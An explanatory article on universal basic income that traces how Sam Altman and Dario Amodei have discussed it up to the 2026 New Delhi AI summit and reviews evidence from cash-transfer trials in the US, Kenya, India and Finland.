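# Altman, Amodei and universal basic income at the February 2026 New Delhi AI summit

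## What universal basic income is, and why AI companies talk about it

In February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi about how artificial intelligence (AI) may disrupt work. The transcripts of their keynotes, Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) and *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), do not contain the words "basic income". Some accounts nevertheless say that the two men called there for a new social deal and named universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, as one possible response. In the transcripts, Altman came closest when he said that "we don't know how to think about" when and whether countries will need new forms of social contract, meaning new terms on which a society shares work, income, taxes and protection.

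Both men have talked about basic income on other occasions. Altman has run OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019. Before that he was president of Y Combinator, which invests in startups. Amodei trained as a biophysicist and worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI for largely the same customers.

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series of international AI summits, after Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and then Seoul and Paris. Bletchley Park focused on the existential risks of the most advanced systems, while New Delhi, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), focused on the real-world impact of AI. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations adopted a nonbinding declaration. AI companies also made two voluntary promises,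 neither of which concerns income support. They said they would publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, partly so that policymakers can see the effect on jobs, and test those systems better in neglected languages.

### What counts as a basic income

The usual definition comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity. According to BIEN's *About basic income*, the payment has five characteristics:

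- It is periodic, for example monthly, so a one-off grant does not qualify.
- It is cash, which rules out food, services and vouchers that people can spend on only one thing.
- It is individual: each person gets their own payment, and the household does not matter.
- It is universal, so everyone gets it.
- It is unconditional, with no means test (a check on the recipient's income or savings) and no duty to work or to look for work.

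The definition doesn't specify the amount, who pays, or which existing benefits the payment would replace, so schemes with opposite effects can both qualify. A payment of $200 a month on top of all current benefits is a basic income, and so is a payment of $1,000 a month that replaces them. A disabled person who now receives $1,500 a month in benefits would gain $200 a month under the first scheme and lose $500 under the second. BIEN's affiliates often disagree about whether the definition should include the amount, according to an explainer from the London School of Economics (LSE).

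Means-tested welfare doesn't meet the last two conditions. The state pays only people below some level of income or savings, and it often requires them to show that they are looking for work. A guaranteed income is closer to universal basic income and easily confused with it. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* uses that name for regular, unconditional cash that goes only to selected residents. For example, a city might send $500 a month to some of its poorer households without conditions.

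A public wealth fund is a publicly owned pool of shares and other assets whose returns the state can pay out to citizens. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes former US labor secretary Robert Reich describing one version, a fund that owns half of all AI shares and sends every citizen a yearly dividend. Such a dividend rises and falls with the fund's returns, whereas most people who propose a basic income have a fixed sum in mind. A yearly cash dividend to everyone would still meet all five of BIEN's conditions, which don't restrict where the money comes from, so the fund is one way to pay for a basic income.

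### The same $1,000 a month under two schemes

A negative income tax is a payment that is largest for people with no income and shrinks as they earn more. It looks much cheaper than a basic income, mostly because of how the costs are counted.

A basic income of $1,000 a month would give $12,000 a year both to a person with no earnings and to one who earns $60,000. If the state also introduced a 20% tax on earnings to help fund it, the person earning $60,000 would pay $12,000 in new tax, leaving her income unchanged. The state could instead run a negative income tax, with a payment that starts at $12,000 and shrinks by 20 cents for each dollar earned. The person with no earnings would get the full $12,000 and the person earning $60,000 would get nothing, so neither would be better or worse off than under the basic income and tax.

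| | No earnings | Earns $60,000 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income: cash paid out | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Basic income: new tax at 20% | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Basic income: gain after tax | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Negative income tax: cash paid out | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |

The gross cost of a scheme is the total it pays out, here $24,000 for the basic income. The net cost is what remains after subtracting what recipients pay back in tax and what the replaced benefits had cost. In the example that is $12,000, the same as for the negative income tax. If the person with no earnings had been drawing $5,000 a year in benefits that the new payment replaces, the net cost falls to $7,000, and so does her gain. A critic can therefore quote $24,000 and a supporter $7,000 for the same scheme, and neither has made an arithmetical mistake. (Somebody still has to supply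 the net cost, and the example leaves open who.)

The two do differ in timing. The state pays a basic income without first checking what people earn, then takes some of it back through tax. With a negative income tax, the state has to know what people earn before it can pay them the right amount. If the person on $60,000 loses her job in March, her basic income keeps arriving, whereas a negative income tax would not adjust until the state learned that her income had dropped. This is a real advantage of basic income as a policy for supporting people who lose their jobs to machines, possibly many at once, though it requires the state to collect and pay out far more money.

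Real negative income tax schemes tend to reduce the payment by more than 20 cents for each dollar earned. According to the LSE explainer, Ontario's pilot in Canada offered a single person up to 16,989 Canadian dollars a year, less half of anything they earned, so the payment ended when earnings reached just under 34,000. A couple could get up to 24,027, well short of twice the single rate. The explainer does not count such payments as a basic income because they are neither individual nor unconditional.

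Both designs appeal to people who dislike welfare offices. Milton Friedman, the economist who made the negative income tax famous in the 1960s, objected to a bureaucracy deciding which poor people deserve help, according to Stanford's history of basic income.

### From AI to a monthly payment

People argued for basic income long before AI existed, for reasons unrelated to it. AI companies have different reasons for discussing it.

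They start with how general the technology is. A loom only weaves cloth, so a weaver it displaces can move to other work. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI may be a more general substitute for human cognitive abilities than earlier technologies were, and may change the economy far faster. If so, AI would also take over many of the tasks that displaced workers might have moved to.

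If that happens, employers need fewer people for the same output, so demand for human labour falls. This can lead to layoffs, lower pay or fewer openings for beginners. In an economic policy framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) cites US evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The output remains, and may grow a great deal, but the income from it goes increasingly to the owners of capital, here the people who own data centres, chips and shares in the companies that use them. At an investors' conference in March 2026, Altman said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if it is "hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*,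 also reports him saying that he does not think anyone knows what to do about it.

Most households share in economic growth through their wages. If less of that growth reaches them as wages, the systems built around wages weaken too. Unemployment insurance replaces part of an old wage until the next job starts, which makes less and less sense if the next job is years away or never comes. As Anthropic points out, effective tax rates on labour are well above those on capital, so when income moves from labour to capital, the state collects from a shrinking share of a growing economy, just as income support costs more. The proposals therefore usually combine cash payments that do not require a job with taxes on something other than wages. Amodei suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a universal basic income if labour displacement turns out to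 be large and permanently lowers the demand for labour.

Even if every step of the argument is correct, it shows only that many people would need an income from something other than work, not that everyone should get one. Amodei himself refers to long-term support for "a significant fraction of the labor force". The case for paying everybody has to rest on the practical difficulty of targeting payments. An official would have to determine whether a particular bookkeeper lost her job to AI or to a bad year, and a graduate who never found a first job has no lost wage to replace. Anthropic leaves the question open, noting that broad payments are simpler but may lack precision, while payments tied to displacement are better targeted but harder to administer.

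The companies also have their own reasons for talking about basic income. Knight writes that AI leaders see it as a support for consumer demand and political stability, and quotes Reich's point that they will need a public with enough money to buy what AI produces. OpenAI has also cited a flattering historical precedent. In an April 2026 policy paper, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, it wrote that the American reforms of the Progressive Era, in the early twentieth century, and the New Deal, in the 1930s, "helped modernize the social contract" after industrialisation. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that critics called the company's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

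### Whether new work replaces the old

Economists dispute the fall in demand for labour more than any other step in the argument. Automation causes that fall only if new tasks do not replace the lost ones, and so far they always have. Most Americans farmed two centuries ago and almost none do today, yet the descendants of those farmers have jobs. The "lump of labour" fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Amodei avoids this fallacy in a January 2026 essay. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, he accepts the farming example and then argues that AI is different.

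How different depends on two mechanisms that Amodei himself names. One is the Jevons paradox. When a technology makes something cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that the total resources going into it rise. If AI halves the price of legal advice and clients then want three times as much, lawyers could end up busier, provided the extra advice still needs lawyers. The other is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from dividing up work even when one is better at all of it. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from surgery.

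Comparative advantage protects people's jobs only while machine time is scarce, as the surgeon's time is, and it doesn't guarantee any particular level of pay. If a machine can do an hour of clerical work for $2 and there are machines to spare, no employer will pay a clerk much more than $2 for that hour. Jobs and wages therefore depend heavily on how scarce computing power remains. Altman wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", Lichtenberg reports, and that business plan is in tension with his optimism about jobs. Reuters' *Altman warns of job losses, hails India’s influence at AI summit* (2026) quotes him telling his audience in New Delhi that "we always find new things to do". Cheap machine intelligence and new jobs can coexist if people keep paying for the company and attention of other people, which is roughly what he expects.

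Amodei's objection is mostly about speed. In his June essay, he writes that the pace of the technology may overwhelm both mechanisms. He made a similar point in May, when Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, cited agriculture, electricity and the internet as proof that capitalism is good at recreating jobs. Amodei said AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies". Fortune (2026) explained that speed matters because the Jevons effect depends on markets and workers having enough time to find the new demand and retrain.

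Rapid job loss alone does not justify a permanent basic income, though. If new jobs eventually replace the lost ones, generous temporary support would be enough. Anthropic treats a temporary shock and a lasting drop in demand for labour as different problems with different remedies, and says it cannot tell which is coming. Amodei calls significant, enduring job loss only "a decent possibility". Altman said in December 2025 that he is "not a long-term jobs doomer". He expects a few painful years and then new kinds of work, which on its face is an argument for help with the transition.

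Economists' models differ on AI's economic effects. Anthropic's framework cites Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) for modest growth, and Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) for scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse. The argument that AI will make a permanent basic income necessary depends on something close to that wage collapse, unlike arguments based on reducing poverty or shrinking the welfare bureaucracy.

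## How Altman and Amodei came to basic income, 2016 to January 2026

Altman's public interest in basic income began in January 2016, when, as president of Y Combinator, he offered to pay for a study that would give a group of people in the United States a basic income for five years. He also looked for a researcher to run it. *Basic Income* (Altman, 2016) describes a basic income as enough money to live on "with no strings attached", which is stricter than BIEN's definition because BIEN sets no amount.

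Altman wanted to know whether people would sit around playing video games or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received. He left out the effect on the cost of living. A study of this kind could hardly measure that effect, because giving a few hundred tenants extra money wouldn't lead landlords to raise rents across a whole city.

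Altman was already "fairly confident" that some version of basic income would arrive nationally as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created great wealth. He also thought that equality of opportunity was impossible without some guaranteed income, and that in 50 years it would seem ridiculous to have used hunger to motivate people to work.

More than 1,000 people applied to run the study. By May, Altman had hired Elizabeth Rhodes, who had just finished a doctorate in social work and political science, and had announced a pilot in Oakland, California (Altman, 2016, *Moving Forward on Basic Income*). The programme eventually paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot. By the time its results came out, Altman had moved on to other designs.

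### A share of the economy

Altman first changed the design in 2017. *American Equity* (Altman, 2017) proposed giving every adult US citizen a yearly share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars a year per citizen and grow until they totalled 10–20% of GDP, which he wanted to happen when GDP per person had doubled.

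Such a payment rises and falls with the economy. Altman wanted this because he believed people who owned something like a share in America would all try to make the country succeed. He was vaguer about how to fund it, but suggested taxing capital and labour at the same rates and eventually replacing some existing aid programmes.

In 2017, Altman called the plan "a new social contract", meaning a floor under everyone's income and no ceiling on anyone's. At the time, the phrase referred to a specific payment. He had used it again in 2021 and 2025 by the time he spoke in New Delhi.

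### The American Equity Fund

In March 2021 Altman said which assets he would tax in an essay called *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). The title refers to the observation that computer chips become twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman hoped AI would do something similar for housing, food and education by removing most of the cost of labour.

Altman's American Equity Fund would take 2.5% a year of the market value of large companies, which they would hand over as shares, and 2.5% a year of the value of private land, which its owners would pay in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to all citizens over 18.

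The easiest way for a company to pay would be to issue new shares. A company with 975 shares would create 25 more for the fund, which would then hold 25 out of 1,000, or 2.5%. The company would spend no cash, but its existing owners' combined stake would shrink to 97.5% after one year and to about 78% after ten. Altman preferred this to a tax on profits, which companies can disguise, defer or move offshore. He also wanted citizens to gain when share prices rise.

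He put the value of US companies at about $50 trillion and that of private land, without the buildings on it, at about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade, which takes growth of about 7% a year, and that the new taxes would knock 15% off the result. For 250 million adults, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Companies | Land | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
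| After doubling | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult per year | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

Altman puts the sum at about $13,500 a year, or a little over $1,100 a month. Most of it would arrive as shares, so only the part from the land tax is clearly the cash that BIEN's definition requires. People could sell their shares (Altman would only forbid them to sell or borrow against future distributions), and anyone short of rent money would have to. Under this calculation, the fund would pay out everything the taxes bring in, so despite its name it would accumulate nothing, unlike a public wealth fund.

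Half of the payment depends on the doubling. At 2021 values, each adult would get $6,800.

The 15% fall is probably too small. If a plot of land earns $5,000 a year in rent and buyers want a 5% return, they will pay $100,000 for it. With an annual tax of 2.5% of the land's value, they would pay only about $66,700, because the tax would take $1,667 of the rent and leave $3,333, a 5% return on that price. The price would be a third lower, and it would fall further if buyers had been counting on rising rents. The same reasoning applies to shares whose owners give up 2.5% of their stake every year. If both land and companies lost a third of their value, the payment would still be about $10,700.

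Altman's projection of $13,500 within ten years also depends on some of the faster growth from AI that he said could make the figure much higher. To soften the transition, he would phase the taxes in and reach the full 2.5% only when GDP had grown by 50%. The last such increase before he wrote had taken 13 years. At that pace, a law passed in 2021 would not have reached the full rate until 2034.

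Altman saw other difficulties himself. Companies might move abroad, so he would tax them according to how much of their revenue came from America. Voters might keep raising their own payments, so he wanted a constitutional amendment to set the permitted range of the tax. He thought a larger problem was that companies might return money to shareholders instead of investing it in growth.

He also argued that $13,500 would buy far more in ten years, because AI would make goods and services cheap. Cheaper home construction, though, would mostly help people who already own land. His example was robots building a house "on land you already own", and his calculation assumes the price of land will double.

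### Computing power instead of cash

By 2024 Altman wondered whether the payment should be money at all. On the *All-In* podcast that May, he said that cash might solve some problems but would not make people happy, and then raised the idea of "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity behind a future AI model (he imagined GPT-7) and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. According to the transcription in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he said that people would then own part of the productivity. Ownership had also been the appeal of the 2017 and 2021 plans.

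Altman was thinking aloud and gave no amounts. But people with no use for their slice would sell it, so unlike an allowance in dollars, its value to them would depend on the price it fetched. In the same interview, he said he believed intelligence could become "too cheap to meter". If so, the slice would fetch very little, perhaps just when many people had lost their jobs and needed to sell it. It would be worth more to people who could run a business with it, who probably need the help less.

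Some Slashdot readers thought it was a sales pitch. One compared Altman's enthusiasm to the farm lobby's enthusiasm for welfare programmes that buy its products. The objection is fair as long as nobody knows who would pay OpenAI for the capacity.

Altman returned to the idea in February 2025 in *Three Observations*. He worried that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". Among the "strange-sounding ideas" that OpenAI was open to, he listed a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth. His 2017 and 2021 plans had covered only US citizens. The purpose had also changed a little, as the budget was meant to let people use a lot of AI and he no longer stressed selling the compute.

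In June he was calmer about the subject. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, expected "whole classes of jobs going away", but thought the world would get rich so quickly that it could seriously consider policies it never could before, which he did not name. He doubted that society would adopt a new social contract all at once and expected gradual changes that would add up over a few decades. A newsletter post, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, summed up his position as "new jobs + a universal income scenario, I guess". Altman had not proposed an income in the essay, so this was a guess, though an easy one given his history.

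### Amodei's early doubts

At least two Anthropic co-founders knew Altman's plan before the public did. He thanked Jack Clark and Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, among others, for reviewing drafts of the 2021 essay.

Dario Amodei told TIME in June 2024 that he doubted basic income would deal with the inequality he feared from AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Advocates For A More Comprehensive Solution*. He wrote about basic income that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on the good that AI could do. He left work and meaning until last and admitted that he lacked clear answers.

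Amodei expected people to stay employed for a while. He argued that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and can expand to employ almost everyone. For example, an auditor whose software did 90% of each audit could take on ten times as many. Even if AI became better at everything, it might remain expensive for some tasks, and people would keep doing those. He thought people could stay employed this way until a little after the arrival of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

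Eventually, he argued, AI would become so capable and cheap that none of this would hold, and society would have to rethink how to organise the economy. "It could be as simple as a large universal basic income for everyone," he wrote, though he suspected that this would "only be a small part of a solution". He also imagined AI systems distributing resources to people for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, based on human values, which is nearly the opposite of an unconditional income. He said that all these solutions had "tons of possible problems".

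Amodei did not explain why basic income would be only a small part of a solution. He thought that meaning comes mostly from relationships and considered the economic problem harder, so his reason was probably not that people would lose their purpose along with their jobs.

### The jobs forecast and the token tax

Amodei gave a better clue in May 2025, in the interview that made him known for his warnings about jobs. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that democracy depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". A monthly payment can replace a wage without restoring this leverage, since people who live on the payment have no labour to withdraw. That would be a good reason to think basic income insufficient, although Amodei did not make the connection.

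Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, so by 2030 at the latest. He considered it very possible that 20% of people would have no job even as the economy grew by 10% a year.

Axios reported no calculation behind these figures. Anthropic's own research at the time showed that people used AI mainly to help with their work and less often to hand it over entirely. Amodei expected that to change in as little as two years. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he repeated the warning for most of 2025 and changed his tone only in May 2026.

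In the same interview, Amodei suggested a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Perhaps 3% of the revenue a company made from each use of a model would go to the government, to be "redistributed in some way". He noted that this was against his own economic interest.

Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. At 3%, raising $1 trillion a year would take about $33 trillion in taxable revenue. Amodei later imagined about $3 trillion a year in revenue for AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the firms that build on AI. Even if the tax applied to all of that, it would raise $90 billion a year, or $360 for each of the 250 million adults in Altman's calculation. That might pay for retraining or help for people who lose their jobs, but a basic income that people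 could live on would need a much higher rate or other taxes as well.

### Anthropic's list of options

In October 2025, Anthropic published a longer list of policies, *Preparing for AI's economic impact*. The nine ideas it covers do not include basic income. Most came from outside researchers, and the company said the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions.

Anthropic sorted the ideas by how badly AI might hurt workers. Four were meant for nearly any scenario: subsidies for employers who train people, tax breaks for retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centres and power lines. Anthropic had long lobbied for faster permits, which would help its own business. If large numbers of people lost jobs or wages, governments could add support for displaced workers and taxes on tokens or computing power. For dramatic job losses and worsening inequality,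 the list included public wealth funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes, and new levies such as a low-rate tax on business wealth.

Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a programme for displaced workers that would start small, at about $700 million a year, or $700 each if a million people qualified. It would grow if displacement increased, possibly funded by taxes on AI revenue.

The economists Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek thought the token tax might work while people were the main consumers in the economy, but that if AI systems became major consumers of resources, governments might have to tax chips and other hardware instead. Governments might then have few other ways to capture any of the gains. Anthropic said that taxes of this kind deserved serious study even though they would reduce its profits.

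Public wealth funds are the closest idea on the list to a basic income. Basic income itself appeared among the company's options in June 2026, when Amodei published his policy essay and the accompanying framework.

### The January 2026 essay

Three weeks before the summit, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, this time about the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he meant to jar people and provoke a public debate. In the sequel, he repeated his forecast about entry-level jobs but added that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

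He had also grown more pessimistic about how long people would stay employable. In 2024 he had expected comparative advantage to keep people in work for some time. Now he argued that the principle starts to break down when AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, because even the small cost of arranging a trade with a human could exceed the benefit. Wages could also be very low for people who still had something to offer.

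Besides the speed of AI, which he has stressed elsewhere, he gave three reasons why displaced workers would struggle to find other work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could normally try another, but AI may disrupt all three at once. AI also tends to match less able workers before more able ones, and he feared that people of lower intellectual ability could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass", since retraining doesn't change ability much. Finally, people often keep the parts of a job that a machine does badly, but AI companies look for these weaknesses and train the next model to fix them, often within months.

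In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Its remedies for job losses are thin. Amodei wanted better real-time data on job displacement, and wanted AI companies to steer their customers towards doing more work with the same staff rather than the same work with fewer people. He also called on the wealthy to give more away and mentioned that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

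He also suggested that companies might keep paying employees long after they stop being economically useful. This is the closest he comes in the essay to an income without work, but it would not help the people who, in his forecast, never get an entry-level job.

Amodei accepted that private efforts would not be enough and that governments would have to act through progressive taxes, which might be general or target AI companies in particular. He warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version of the tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". He did not propose basic income or say how governments should spend the revenue. He described all his remedies as "ways to buy time" and hoped that AI itself would later help restructure markets to work for everyone.

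### Before New Delhi

Amodei expected job losses sooner than Altman did, or at least he was the only one to give numbers and dates. Their views of the technology were closer. In 2021 Altman had predicted that within five years software would read legal documents and give medical advice, and by 2025 chatbots were doing both. They disagreed mainly about how well people would cope. Altman wrote in June 2025 that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything", and he expected them to find new things to do, as they had after the industrial revolution. Amodei thought the labour market could recover as it had after farming was mechanised, but he would "bet pretty strongly against it".

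Neither man thought cash was enough. Altman wanted people to own part of whatever produces the wealth, and he had warned that redistribution alone would fail if housing, healthcare and education kept getting more expensive. Amodei thought the economy might need a new form that nobody had yet described well.

They also expected different people to pay. The taxes Altman proposed in 2021 would fall on landowners and on the shareholders of every large company, including companies outside AI. Amodei looked first to AI companies and to rich people, including himself, but never specified what the public should receive. For universal basic compute, Altman specified what people would receive but not who would pay for it.

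## What trials of cash payments had shown

Ten years before he spoke in New Delhi, Altman had offered to fund a study of cash payments. The payments in that study ended more than two years before his speech. Researchers had also tested regular cash payments in Kenya, Finland, Germany and India. All of these trials had an end date and most covered only selected people, so none was a full universal basic income, but they do show what people did with the money.

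### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profits gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 similar people received $50 a month. The payments totalled almost $40 million. OpenAI provided $24 million of that through OpenResearch, which Altman founded, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Research grants, some from the US government, paid for the data collection and analysis.

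The participants were 21 to 40 years old and came from households with incomes of at most three times the federal poverty line. Their average household income was about $29,900 a year, so $1,000 a month raised it by 40%. Because people with higher incomes could not take part, the payments were a guaranteed income in the Stanford Basic Income Lab's terms.

Everyone who enrolled received $50 a month at first, and the researchers later drew lots for the $1,000. The control group continued to receive $50, which probably helped keep people in the study. Near the end, 96% of participants still answered the main survey.

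*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients worked slightly less than the control group. (Rhodes is the researcher Altman hired in 2016.) In the January 2026 version, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,800 a year lower, a difference of about 5%. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar of payment, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents, leaving the household about 72 cents better off.

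The size of the fall in employment is uncertain. The researchers' preferred estimate is 4.1 points, with a margin of error that runs from just under 1 point to more than 7. It uses the records that employers file with state unemployment agencies where the researchers had them, and participants' survey answers for everyone else. The records imply a fall of 6.6 points, and the survey answers 2.3. The records leave out gig work and some self-employment, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had switched to such work. OpenResearch's page *NBER Working Paper* gives the abstract of the original 2024 version, in which employment fell by 2.0 points and income by $1,500.

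Employment rose sharply in both groups during the study because it began during the pandemic. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports a rise from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group. Because the control group's employment rose about as much, the recipients' 14-point rise is not evidence that the payments raised employment.

The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, reviewed more than 40 other American pilots and concluded that cash strengthens employment. But its memo *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws partly on programmes without random assignment and on recipients' own accounts. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised trials. Many pilots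 were also less generous. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, for example, recipients got $400 a month for less than a year, and researchers found no significant effect on employment.

### What the recipients did with the time and money

The Texas and Illinois recipients used most of the time they gained for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. The researchers had also wondered whether the payments would let people hold out for better jobs. Recipients stayed out of work a little longer, for an average of 8.6 months at a time instead of 7.8, but the jobs they found were no better. They showed more interest in starting a business but were not measurably more likely to start one.

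Education is harder to judge. *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, from CBPP, a think tank that favours more generous benefits, stresses that recipients in their twenties moved most of their lost working time into education. The researchers themselves are more cautious, because they found no significant effect on degrees and the apparent gains among younger people could be due to chance.

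Recipients saved hardly any of the money. Their spending rose most on everyday goods and services, including rent, transport and food, according to CBS News. However, the extra spending they reported accounts for only about 30% of the payments, and the fall in household income accounts for another 28%. Vivalt and colleagues think people under-reported their spending, which is common. In 2022 the US government's consumer survey captured only about 73% of comparable spending.

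Recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the control group in the first year, but not significantly so in the second, and the gain had disappeared by the end of the trial. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues found in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) large but short-lived improvements in stress and food security, and no gain in mental health after the first year. Recipients went to hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more often, but their physical health did not improve by their own account or in clinical tests. OpenResearch acknowledges that cash alone cannot solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

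The effect on work, by contrast, grew in the second and third years. It then seems to have shrunk as the payments neared their end and recipients looked harder for jobs. According to OpenResearch, the cash made recipients see work as more important, both for individuals and for society.

In a follow-up paper, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) studied the people recipients lived with. Those people's income fell by about $1,700 a year, nearly as much as the recipients' did. Partners were less likely to win a promotion or move to a better job, which might matter long after the payments stop. Other household members were more likely to be in education or training. Recipients also gave more money to friends and family.

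### Whole villages in Kenya and India

The trial closest to BIEN's definition is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in selected villages. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* reports a sample of 14,474 households in 295 villages, including a control group of villages that receive nothing. Adults in some villages get about $22.50 a month for 12 years. Others got the same monthly amount for only two years, and a third group got two years' worth of money as a lump sum.

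In *Universal Basic Income* (2023), Banerjee, Faye and colleagues compared the villages after about two years. By then, all the paid villages had received roughly the same amount, and only people on the 12-year plan expected more. Any difference between the 12-year and two-year villages should therefore come from the promise of future payments.

The promise seems to have mattered. The 12-year villages had 25% more businesses outside farming than the control villages, and the net revenues of such businesses nearly doubled. Most of the growth was in shops. Business grew noticeably less in the two-year villages. People on the 12-year plan did not work less overall, but they shifted hours from farm wage work to their own businesses. They also ate more protein and reported less depression.

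Lump sums did at least as well for business. OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reported that people who got them did best, opening more businesses and earning more from them than people on the 12-year plan. Banerjee and colleagues are more guarded, because the differences between the lump-sum and 12-year villages could be due to chance, and the lump sums did less for mental health. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who wants monthly payments mainly to help poor villages grow. A lump sum can buy a shop's first stock at once, and it costs a fraction of what 12 years of payments do. (Two of the paper's authors, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.)

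In India, the Self-Employed Women's Association, a trade union, ran a smaller trial in the state of Madhya Pradesh in 2011 and 2012 with money from UNICEF. Everyone in eight villages received a monthly payment for about a year and a half, at first 200 rupees for an adult and 100 for a child. The organisers compared these villages with 12 similar ones. They reported better nutrition and school attendance, and found that people worked more, often on their own farms instead of for wages. Some of the organisers were campaigners for basic income, but the Kenyan trial, which covers many more villages, found a similar move towards self-employment, so the Indian result is plausible.

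Other cash programmes in poor countries have had similar effects. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, quotes the abstract of an analysis of 115 studies in low- and middle-income countries, which found that unconditional cash made people work more on average. The difference from the American result makes sense if poor households lack money to invest. A villager who buys a sewing machine with the cash can earn more per hour, but a warehouse worker near Chicago has little comparable to buy.

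Cash payments may also improve health more where people are poorer. Time (2026) reported that infant mortality fell by 48% in Kenyan households that received cash from GiveDirectly, whereas Miller and colleagues found no effect on the health of American recipients' children.

### Unemployed Finns and working Germans

Finland's trial mainly tested whether unemployed people take more jobs if they can keep their benefits. In 2017 and 2018, the benefits agency Kela paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58, with no conditions and no means test, according to Kela's *Basic income experiment* (2020). The payment was about equal to basic unemployment benefit after tax, so recipients gained little while they were out of work but kept the whole payment if they found a job. Participation was compulsory, as The Nomad Today points out, so the results do not depend on who volunteered.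 Kela compared the recipients with people who were on its unemployment benefit in November 2016 but had not been selected, according to VATT, a Finnish economic research institute.

Finland's trial had hardly any effect on employment. There was no difference in the first year, and recipients worked six days more in the second, according to the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results*. That increase is hard to interpret because Finland introduced stricter rules for unemployed people in 2018, as the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) acknowledges. Recipients reported less mental strain and more satisfaction with their lives. The employment result disappointed people who had hoped that the old benefit rules were what kept the unemployed from working, but it was also evidence against the view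 that the unemployed look for work only because officials make them.

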